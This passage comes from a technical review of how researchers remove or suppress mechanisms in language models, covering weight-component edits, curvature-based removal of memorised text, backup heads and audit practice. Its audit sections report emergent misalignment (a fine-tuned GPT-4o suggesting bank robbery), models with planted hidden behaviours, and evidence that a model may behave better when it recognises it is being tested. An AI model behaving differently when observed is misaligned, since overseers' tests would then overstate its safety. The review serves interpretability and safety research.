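With 10 examples, the LoRA was trained on only about 400 tokens that it had to leave unchanged, all close to emoticons. It learned to preserve the model's behavior on that kind of text and did more damage elsewhere. With 947 examples, it was trained on about 38,000 such tokens and did better than the manual edit on both measures. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the interpretability company where VPD's lead researchers work, describes the two approaches' side effects as similarly low but acknowledges a remaining gap.

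The result is still of some interest because the manual edit involved no training beyond the decomposition and was the first technique the researchers tried. Training the LoRAs also made use of VPD, since the training examples came from tokens on which the emoticon subcomponent was active. Without the decomposition, the researchers would have had to find and label emoticons another way.

Bushnaq and colleagues call their emoticon example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them. Most unwanted mechanisms won't be as separate from the rest of the model. The edit also replaced a mechanism's output, so it doesn't show what side effects would come from removing the model's ability to predict emoticons.

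### Changing one number to forget German

A later exploratory experiment used the same decomposition to make the model worse at German. The weights stayed frozen, and only the scale factors of 16 subcomponents that appeared related to German were trained. A factor of 1 leaves a subcomponent unchanged, and a factor of 0 deletes it. The training objective was to raise the loss on German to 10.8 nats, the level of random guessing, while keeping predictions on English the same.

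This worked, but both it and LoRA usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well. The experimenter had meant to protect everything except German, but had supplied only English as the retain set. Most of the 16 subcomponents had labels about foreign text in general, and only one had a label that mentioned German alone. Training only that subcomponent's scale factor reduced the model's performance on German to the level of guessing and left French and Spanish almost untouched.

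The edit needed about four tokens of German to reach that level with less than 0.1 nats of damage to English, while LoRA needed 32. This comparison favors the subcomponent edit, because the decomposition and its labels had already used much more German text. But the choice of matrix alone doesn't explain the advantage, since a LoRA restricted to the matrix that contains the German subcomponent still damaged the other languages.

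Even the one-number edit hurt the model's performance on Italian. The subcomponent turned out to respond to Italian too, so its label was incomplete. A label can help a developer predict side effects, but the developer still has to measure them.

The successful scale factor was also negative. Training had reversed the subcomponent rather than deleted it, so German text pushed the model in the opposite direction. This resembles clamping a latent to a negative value, and the resulting loss doesn't measure the effect of simply deleting the subcomponent.

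### Removing attention components, and larger models

The mechanisms in these experiments mostly affect which token the model predicts next. Cao and colleagues used ASPD, their activation-based decomposition, to remove part of an attention pattern in GPT-2 small. When the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", some attention heads attend to the repeated name, Mary, and cause later heads to attend to it less. In one such head, Cao and colleagues identified a component of the query weights and a component of the key weights that together produce much of the head's attention to the repeated name.

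An attention score is the dot product of a query from one position and a key from another. The two components contribute the term

(v_Q·x)(v_K·y)(u_Q·u_K),

where x and y are the activations at the two positions. Subtracting both components from the weights strongly suppressed attention to the repeated name. But it also removed the query component's products with every other key component, and the other way round. The experiment shows that the pair supports the pattern. It does not measure what else the pair supports.

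Cao and colleagues tested side effects more systematically on one matrix in each of three models. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and picked a target feature from it. They subtracted the components that seemed to affect this feature most and ran the edited matrix on a million tokens. Their score is the change in the target feature divided by the change in all other features. The table reports this score relative to the score from subtracting the same number of random components, so 1 means no better than chance.

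| Decomposition | Targets | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | One | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| ASPD | Several | 2.8 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| Transcoder | One | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Transcoder | Several | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| VPD | One | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| VPD | Several | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

ASPD did much better than VPD, even though it lacks the two requirements that were supposed to make subtraction safe. A transcoder that Cao and colleagues adapted so its parts could serve as weight components also beat VPD everywhere and beat ASPD on Gemma. Learning components from activations therefore seems to help with this kind of edit, at least at these sizes.

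The scores are less impressive in absolute terms. For a single target in Qwen, the raw score was 0.053, so the change in the target feature was only about a twentieth of the change in the other features. Some of those changes may not have affected the model's predictions, which the test didn't measure. The test also defined targets as sparse autoencoder features, which may favour methods that learn similar features. VPD may also have decomposed these matrices badly.

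### Removing memorised text by curvature

Language models can recite long passages from their training data word for word. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to suppress this whole category of behaviour in OLMo-2 7B, a model of practical size, without listing the passages.

The experiments relied on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its trained value. For a single memorised passage, some directions in the weights have high curvature because a small change along them stops the model from reciting the passage correctly. Different passages depend on different directions, so each of these directions has low curvature when averaged over a large body of text. Directions that many inputs share have a higher average curvature.

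The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix, record the average products of its inputs with each other (A) and of the gradients at its output with each other (G).
2. Find the eigenvectors of both, vⱼ for A and uᵢ for G. The matrix W is then a sum of rank-one pieces Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
3. Estimate the curvature of each piece as λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two eigenvalues.
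4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Suppose G has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 2 and 1. The four pieces have curvatures of 6, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 12. Keeping 60% of that total requires at least 7.2, so the edit keeps the first two pieces and deletes the others.

Merullo and colleagues split weight matrices into components and sorted them by how much the average loss depends on each one. Unlike VPD's subcomponents, these components are orthogonal to each other and are not trained to each do a single job. They edited two matrices in each of three late layers, and used a small set of memorised passages to choose the layers and the strength of the edit.

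They compared the result with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which individual weights to delete so that the loss rises on a given set of memorised passages but stays low on other text. The table gives accuracy on each test.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation, training-data passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Exact recitation, historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
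| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Other facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Trivia with the source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Logical expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |

Neither method had used the historical quotations, so they test whether the removal extends to memorised text in general. The curvature edit performed far better on them. It also did slightly less damage on ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8 (about 0.18 nats of extra loss per token), while BalancedSubnet raised it to 23.6.

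The edit impaired arithmetic and factual recall. The edited model lost a third of its accuracy on the word problems. In one example, it reasoned the same way as the original and got the right three numbers (20, 80 and 160), but added them up to 220 instead of 260. It still answered trivia questions fairly well when the prompt included the source text, so it had mainly lost the stored facts, not the ability to use them.

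The edit damaged some stored facts much more than others. For common relations, such as a country's largest city, accuracy changed by a few percentage points at most. For the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, it fell by 78% of its original level. This is because the method uses low average curvature to identify what the model seldom uses, and by that measure a rare but useful fact looks much like a memorised passage. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* acknowledges that the edit can be heavy-handed.

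The experiment doesn't show whether arithmetic depends on memorised sums. Merullo and colleagues point out that precise calculation may instead need specialised directions that few other tasks use. If so, a finer method could remove memorisation without damaging arithmetic, which would be impossible if arithmetic depended on memorised sums.

The curvature estimate may also matter less than the results suggest. Deleting the weakest pieces of an ordinary matrix factorisation, using data only to choose the settings, reduced recitation to 3.0% on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. The curvature edit was clearly better on quotations in the smaller 1B model, where it reduced recitation to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the factorisation edit.

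Removal can also help when the memorised material is useless. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on a tenth of its images. After the curvature edit, the model gave 3.5% of these images their false labels, down from 81.6%, and gave 66.5% their true labels. As a side effect, accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, because memories of the false labels had been interfering with the general mechanisms.

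Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memories from either kind of model, and expect that further training could bring some of them back.

### How far the results can be compared

Only some of these edits were evaluated with the same measure. The numpy erasure and the emoticon edit were both measured by KL divergence on general text, but they concern different models and behaviours. The curvature edit's 0.18 nats is a rise in loss, which can stay small even when predictions change a great deal. That edit also removed a whole class of text, whereas the numpy edit removed one completion.

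Direct comparisons between methods gave mixed results. LoRA outperformed a hand-edited subcomponent when it had plenty of examples, but did worse than a single scale factor when it had very few. The curvature edit removed more unseen memorised text than BalancedSubnet but preserved less arithmetic and factual knowledge. Because the two methods removed different amounts, this comparison doesn't show which has fewer side effects for the same amount of removal.

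None of these experiments removes the same behaviour through neurons, latents and weight components. The experiments on weight components also did not use the hazardous-knowledge questions used to compare latent clamping with RMU, or the CounterFact edits used to compare MEMIT with AlphaEdit. The numpy swap would be a convenient first comparison, because ROME can also make a model answer "pd" with a rank-one change to one matrix. Vigouroux and Sharkey compared their components only with those from the target-only shortcut.

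## When other mechanisms take over the removed one's work

A removal can also leave everything else undamaged but fail to stop the unwanted behaviour, because another mechanism produces it. A duplicate already does the same job, so removing one copy changes little. A backup contributes little before the removal and more after it. In relearning, the behaviour disappears after the removal, but later training brings it back.

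Researchers can tell a duplicate from a backup by deleting the target while holding every other part at the output it had before the deletion. A duplicate still supplies the behaviour, but a backup can't, because its output is fixed at the level it had while the target was working. Relearning requires a change to the weights, so it can't explain a behaviour that is still present immediately after the removal.

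### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known backup mechanisms are in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. The other four did somewhat different things, and one of these seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

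Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so could make it less dependent on any one part. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late neuron blocks, which normally lower the logit (score) of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

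In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and tested them on ordinary training text. Other parts of the network compensated for the missing head, but the compensation was incomplete and varied a lot from case to case.

### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" parts already respond to the target in the intact model, and that removing the target just extends that response along the same line. On this account, the parts don't start responding only after a failure, as the word "backup" suggests.

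They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons between their value on a statement and their value on its opposite. They called the position λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. For each of 81 later parts of the models, they then measured its contribution E to the correct verdict and fitted a line:

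E = a + γλ.

Suppose a is 1 and γ is −3. The part contributes −2 in the intact model, so it opposes the correct verdict. It contributes 1 at the midpoint and 4 at the opposite value. Researchers running an ablation study would report that a backup had activated, although the part followed the same rule throughout.

Of the 81 parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, meaning they compensated, and 16 had a positive slope, meaning they weakened along with the target. The lines also predicted the contributions at intermediate positions left out of the fit. A part that stayed idle until the target failed would have given a flat stretch followed by a rise. In the circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John", seven of the ten heads the method could test followed such a line, and all seven compensated. The main evidence comes from one true-or-false task,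 and the researchers had selected the 81 parts because they write words related to truth.

This account gives another reason to be careful about setting values to zero. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to 2 removes the distinction. Setting it to 0 on a true statement puts λ at −2, past the value for a false statement, so later parts of the network may compensate more than they would for a loss of information alone.

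Some apparent compensation may come from ordinary corrections between layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*) tested seven model families and found that in five of them, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they removed the previous layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer could instead write in the direction of the missing contribution, most strongly in early layers. They caution that such inputs never arise in normal use and that this response may have a different cause from the ordinary corrections.

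### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the damage each kind of response repairs. They used the same name task and removed heads that copy the correct name. The loss in the final score is then

H = D − R − B − N.

D is the contribution the removed heads used to make. R is the gain from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name the model already predicts, and lower it less when that prediction is weaker. B is the net change in all the other heads and neuron blocks. N is the effect of rescaling activations before the output.

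In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the other parts 0.51. Among the Pythia models, repair was smaller in larger models. When the removed contribution was worth 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model fully compensated and ended about 0.05 above its original score, while the 12-billion-parameter model lost about 0.38.

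Larger models still had backups. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a somewhat larger removal caused a drop of 0.58 logits, and holding the main backup heads at their original outputs increased the drop to 0.88. But it took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response in the largest model, compared with one head in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the changes in these heads may partly cancel each other out, but have not tested this.

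This evidence covers one task and models of modest size. If the trend holds more widely, a removal that looks harmless in a small model may damage a large one, and tests on small models would make developers too confident.

### Finding a backup before it matters

If ablating part of a network has little effect, that part may be unimportant, or other parts may have taken over its work. McGrath and colleagues warn that important parts may be especially likely to have replacements, so ranking parts by the damage their removal causes can put them in the wrong order.

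*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in an intact model, a completely idle backup can look identical to an irrelevant part by its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. The method therefore removes each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after the target has been removed. A candidate scores highly if its removal has a larger effect the second time.

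In a test on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, lowered the figure to 40%, so the method was detecting replacements for the name movers in particular. It is less reliable elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head actually performed.

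These backups already contributed 0.57 logits to the correct name in the intact model, and they contributed 1.68 after the name movers were removed. Their contribution grew step by step as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers, which fits a continuous response better than an on/off switch.

Backups can also hide side effects. If an edit damages a mechanism that should have been kept, that mechanism's backups may keep the answers on the retain set correct, but the model then has less protection against the next edit. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals did in total.

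### Why a sparse decomposition drops duplicates

Parameter decomposition looks for the fewest components that can reproduce the model's output, which makes duplicate mechanisms harder to find. Suppose two mechanisms each raise the logit of the right token by 10, and there is only one other token. With both mechanisms, the right token is almost certain. With one, its probability is still 99.995%, and the KL divergence from the original output is about 0.00005 nats. Labelling the second mechanism as unneeded therefore barely reduces accuracy and avoids the whole penalty for using it.

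Testing the worst possible combinations of deletions doesn't reveal a second mechanism that can produce the same behaviour. These tests delete only the parts labelled as unneeded, so the first mechanism always remains and produces the behaviour even when the second is deleted. If a developer then removes the first mechanism, the second, which is among the weights labelled as unneeded, still produces the behaviour.

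Wang and colleagues had described the same problem for circuits. If a model has two identical circuits and either is enough, an account that names just one reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly. They therefore also required an account to be complete, meaning that it must still match the model after the same parts are removed from both. Their circuit of 26 heads, including backups, did not fully meet this standard. When they searched for the removals that produced the greatest mismatch, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 87% of the model's original score.

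Vigouroux and Sharkey devised a rough test for duplicates that a decomposition missed. They delete a subcomponent from the full model and from a reduced model that contains only the subcomponents the decomposition found. If the deletion does much more harm in the reduced model, something outside the decomposition was probably compensating for the loss in the full model. They flagged a subcomponent if its deletion added more than 0.2 nats of divergence in the reduced model and less than 0.1 in the full one.

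The test was checked on a small model that had to copy a number from its input. Training randomly switched off one or the other of its two attention layers, so each had to learn to copy on its own. Both layers' outputs passed through a final matrix, which had no duplicate. The test flagged many of the attention subcomponents, which confirmed that the decomposition had missed copies.

The test also flagged some subcomponents in the CSS decomposition, which is preliminary evidence of missed duplicates there. It found no such evidence for the numpy and pandas completions, but this is only weak reassurance. The test works only when a deletion does close to zero harm in the full model, and many of those deletions did more harm in the full model than in the reduced one. The test can also assess only a small fraction of subcomponents.

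### Edited facts that come back

A duplicate may also operate only on certain prompts, in which case ordinary tests won't reveal it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call the result superficial editing. In their example, an editing method changes the model's answer to "The President of the United States is" from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, but the old answer returns when the prompt begins with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

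The table shows results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with three closed-form editing methods. The longer prompts began with a Wikipedia summary about the old answer.

| Method | New answer on the plain prompt | Old answer on the longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 55% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 53% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 73% |

Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which an edit had already proved superficial, so these rates don't measure how often edits fail in general. The longer prompts also mention the old answer, and the model may partly be copying it.

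The researchers' internal measurements suggest that copying is only part of the explanation. At the prompt's last token, the neuron blocks lowered the old answer's probability, while some attention layers late in the model raised it. They traced this increase to particular heads, and to directions in those heads' output weights that carry the old fact. The three methods in the table change neuron blocks in earlier layers and leave these heads unchanged. Models that had gone through unlearning showed a similar pattern.

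Later training could strengthen remnants of a removed mechanism, which would look like relearning. Li and colleagues' attempted repair after unlearning brought back some of the erased facts, but the model may have learned them afresh. The evidence for remnants would be stronger if an edited model recovered a fact much faster than a similar model learned it for the first time.

### Completeness can cost selectivity

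To eliminate the behaviour, a developer has to remove every mechanism that can produce it. Each further removal changes more weights that other mechanisms also use. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with various sets of eight heads and measured the KL divergence on unrelated text.

| Heads removed along with the name movers | Divergence on unrelated text |
|---|---|
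| The eight known backups | 0.09 |
| The eight that their method ranked highest | 0.14 |
| The next eight in the ranking | 0.86 |
| Eight chosen at random | 0.24 |

Removing the known backups had fairly small side effects, so removing a mechanism completely doesn't always do much damage. The side effects grew steeply when a developer went further down the list in case there were backups beyond the first eight. They could also be worse in larger models if the backups are spread over dozens of heads.

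Deleting the components that compensate doesn't always stop the compensation. The copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 XL normally lower the correct name's logit by 0.41, but by only about 0.09 after the ten name-copying heads are removed. Deleting the copy-suppression heads as well would eliminate the remaining 0.09 reduction and make the behaviour slightly stronger. To prevent the compensation, the developer would have to keep these heads lowering the logit by as much as before instead of deleting them.

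An alternative is to remove a step that every duplicate depends on. In Vigouroux and Sharkey's copying model, for example, a single edit to the final matrix stops both duplicates. But in a language model, many other mechanisms are likely to rely on such a step. One neuron in Olmo, for instance, helps choose between "she" and "he" for both factual and stereotyped prompts.

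## Acting on a mechanism found in an audit

An audit is a search of a trained model for unwanted behaviour or knowledge, and for the part of the model that causes it. Researchers practise on models with planted faults. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent questions a model over several turns, using tools, and then predicts the model's hidden behaviour.

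An auditor who finds the mechanism behind a behaviour still has to find out what else the mechanism does before deciding whether to remove it.

### Why a finding does not justify a deletion

Auditors observe a mechanism on the prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour, usually a narrow set, so they don't know what the mechanism does on other text. This is why deleting components found from target prompts alone did so much damage in the numpy experiment.

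Li and Subramani (2026) measured how specific such findings are in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10%. Each task's set contained the parts kept for at least half of its prompts. They then zeroed each set and tested the model on new prompts from all six tasks.

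In tests on attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, removing the parts identified for a task lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 points more than removing the parts identified for another task. A second scoring method gave a gap of 5.4 points. Most of these parts serve every task, so an auditor could correctly find that they matter for a behaviour and still harm performance on other tasks by deleting them.

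With single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points, so the sets were much more specific. But a task's set contained a median of only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered on any one prompt. An auditor who looks at a few prompts will therefore miss most of the neurons involved in the behaviour on others. Li and Subramani tried sparse autoencoder latents in one model, and the results resembled those for neurons.

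*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a successful intervention on one part of a network does not show that the part is the behaviour's only cause.

### Removing gender from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the clearest successes in finding a mechanism and then removing it, using a method called SHIFT. The method was tested on a small classifier that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the classifier's training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could learn to rely on gender.

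The researchers found the 67 latents that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy and looked at the text that activated each one. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to the choice of profession and set them to zero. This required no examples of male nurses or female professors.

The table shows results on a balanced test set. The gender column gives the share of answers that matched the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier did not use gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

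| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents zeroed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents zeroed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons set to their averages | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The neurons did worse than the latents, even though the researchers used the balanced data to help choose the neurons but not the latents. They had planned to choose the neurons by hand as well, but could interpret almost none of them.

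Marks and colleagues warn that zeroing latents may disrupt the intended signal and that retraining can restore some of it. The improvement after retraining is consistent with this, but the classifier may also have learned to use the remaining information better.

This experiment doesn't show what the removal would damage in a model that writes text. The classifier has only one task, and gender is irrelevant to it. A language model does need information about gender, as the damage to factual answers in *GKnow* showed.

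### Latents for a toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a finding about a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to intervene in it. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully in general. After the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

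The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning and took the 1,000 latents whose activation had increased most. They then steered the model with each one, adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations at every token. The latent with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting its direction from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the harmful answers.

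The main check on side effects allowed at most 10% of answers to be incoherent. A model could pass this check and still lose knowledge or skills, because a wrong answer can be coherent. The latent also fires on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, and on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by asking it to play a role. Deleting it might make the model worse at writing villains or at recognising such prompts, and counting harmful answers would not reveal either loss.

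Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with a single latent made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment. But the harmful fine-tuning had also weakened latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, and suppressing one latent that grew stronger doesn't repair those.

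Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what the behaviour was, could trigger it easily and had a copy of the model from before the problem arose. Many auditors will have none of these advantages.

### When an ablation is weak evidence

Auditors also use ablation to test whether they have found the right mechanism. If the behaviour disappears, the part they removed may have been causing it. But the ablation may instead have had the side effect of damaging something general that the behaviour depends on, which makes the audit's evidence harder to interpret.

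Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed latents associated with the model's awareness that it was being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, this sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, in which case ordinary test results are too optimistic. Or the suppression may, as a side effect, have weakened something else that supports good behaviour. A developer would respond very differently to these two explanations, so the experiment needs controls that can distinguish them.

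The usual control, removing random parts, is as weak here as it was for neurons. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), another model scored 67 behaviours, such as conciseness and refusal, on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering along random directions moved the scores by about 0.007. Steering towards one behaviour detectably changed the scores of between a third and a half of the others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. A larger effect than a random direction's may therefore show only that a direction represents something in the model. A stricter control is to remove a mechanism for a different behaviour, as Li and Subramani did with sets of parts from other tasks.

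The control should also change the activations by about as much as removing the target does. Suppose an auditor zeroes a latent with a strength of 5. Zeroing one random latent with a strength of 0.5 changes the activations only a tenth as much. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random latents to the control set until the two changes are about the same size. If the directions are at right angles, this takes 100 latents of strength 0.5, since 0.5 × √100 = 5.

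*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) combined random controls with a test on an unrelated task, using GPT-2 small. The target task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Huang used half of the prompts to pick the five attention heads that mattered most and the other half to test them. Zeroing one of these heads at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers.

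The heads clearly mattered, but removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to arithmetic questions by about 0.27 nats. The effects on copying and arithmetic differed by 0.14 nats, and about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large. In a larger repeat of the experiment, the difference shrank to 0.06 nats, and 27% of random sets equaled or exceeded it. At least for GPT-2 small, there is no firm evidence that the heads do anything specific to copying.

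Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the damage to arithmetic, because GPT-2 small answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly even before the ablation. Huang also found a fault in existing ablation code, which zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads' contributions. Correcting this fault changed all five of the heads ranked most important.

A control can also be too imprecise to settle the question. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that makes a model abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found one that predicted these reversals fairly well. Deleting it at every layer reduced the reversal rate by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. As a control, they deleted a direction from the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B that had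 failed their test of predictive accuracy. This reduced the rate by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so deleting the control direction could have had as large an effect as deleting the real one.

The comparison also leaves out one kind of side effect. Deleting the direction changed some of the model's first answers, before any user had objected. Aamir and Bin Adil counted only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the deletion. This was sensible, because the model has to give a correct answer before it can abandon one, but a question that the edited model could no longer answer correctly would be excluded from the results instead of counted as damage.

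The audit procedure in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) treats a latent as a plausible cause only if ablating it reduces the unwanted behaviour and leaves unrelated behaviour intact. This is a good minimum standard, but it can miss damage to the model's behaviour on kinds of text that the "unrelated" prompts rarely include.

### The options after a finding

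A developer who trusts the finding can act on it in several ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring a model and modifying it as separate goals, and a mechanism can suit one but not the other.

| Option | Reversibility | Selectivity | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp the latent while the model runs | The developer can switch it off at any time | Can apply only when the latent fires or a topic comes up | Anyone who has the weights can leave it out |
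| Edit the weights | The developer can restore a saved copy | Affects every input that overlaps with the edit | Stays in every copy, but later training may undo it |
| Retrain with the mechanism suppressed | The developer can restore a saved copy | Hard to predict | Stays in every copy, but later training may undo it |
| Leave it and monitor | There is nothing to undo | Outputs don't change unless the alarm triggers an action | The behaviour remains |

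Once a developer has published a model's weights, restoring a saved copy no longer helps, because other people keep the edited version.

Clamping suits an uncertain finding because the developer can undo the clamp, but its side effects are hard to predict. Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The similarity between two behaviours' directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. A direction that looked unrelated to refusal could still change how often the model refused. Those experiments steered at every token, so a clamp that applies only when a latent fires should disturb other behaviours less.

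Two retraining methods aim to stop fine-tuning from strengthening an unwanted trait. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, deletes the directions of unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Because the activations already contain the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. Both methods are less suited to removing a mechanism that the model already has, unless the developer can go back to a version from before the trait developed.

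Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of the second method in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on examples of either hallucination (making up facts) or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily). As a control, they ran the same fine-tuning without steering.

Steering against hallucination also made the models refuse far more harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 91.2% to 6.3% in the largest model, from 72.3% to 4.4% in the second and from 61.0% to 22.0% in the third. The intended effect was much smaller, since hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above in all three. The usual checks showed almost no problems. Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering got stronger, and the answers stayed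 coherent.

These side effects were welcome, probably because the fine-tuning data had weakened refusal and the steering counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy had worse side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. In the largest model, that rate ended at its starting value, but compliance with unsafe requests on a different test rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small changes may be noise. The large changes show that a developer who checks only general knowledge and coherence can miss a major change in safety.

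Ordinary retraining is sometimes enough to remove a harmful behaviour. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. The same amount of correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%. After longer training of both kinds, the model trained on health advice had stopped showing the general harmful behaviour, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code.

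For dangerous knowledge, permanence matters most, and no option provides it reliably. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed unlearning methods up to mid-2026 and found that no family of them achieves true forgetting, defined as producing a model equivalent to one trained without the unwanted data. Methods that edit a small part of the weights depend on the knowledge being cleanly isolable, which is only approximately true in large models.

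Monitoring avoids the problem of shared weights, because a latent can be a good warning sign even if deleting it would cause a lot of damage. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad. Their tests of the model's answers detected misalignment only when at least 25% of the health-advice data or 75% of the code data was bad. However, monitoring leaves the behaviour in place, so it is a poor choice if a single failure would be unacceptable.

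### A worked decision

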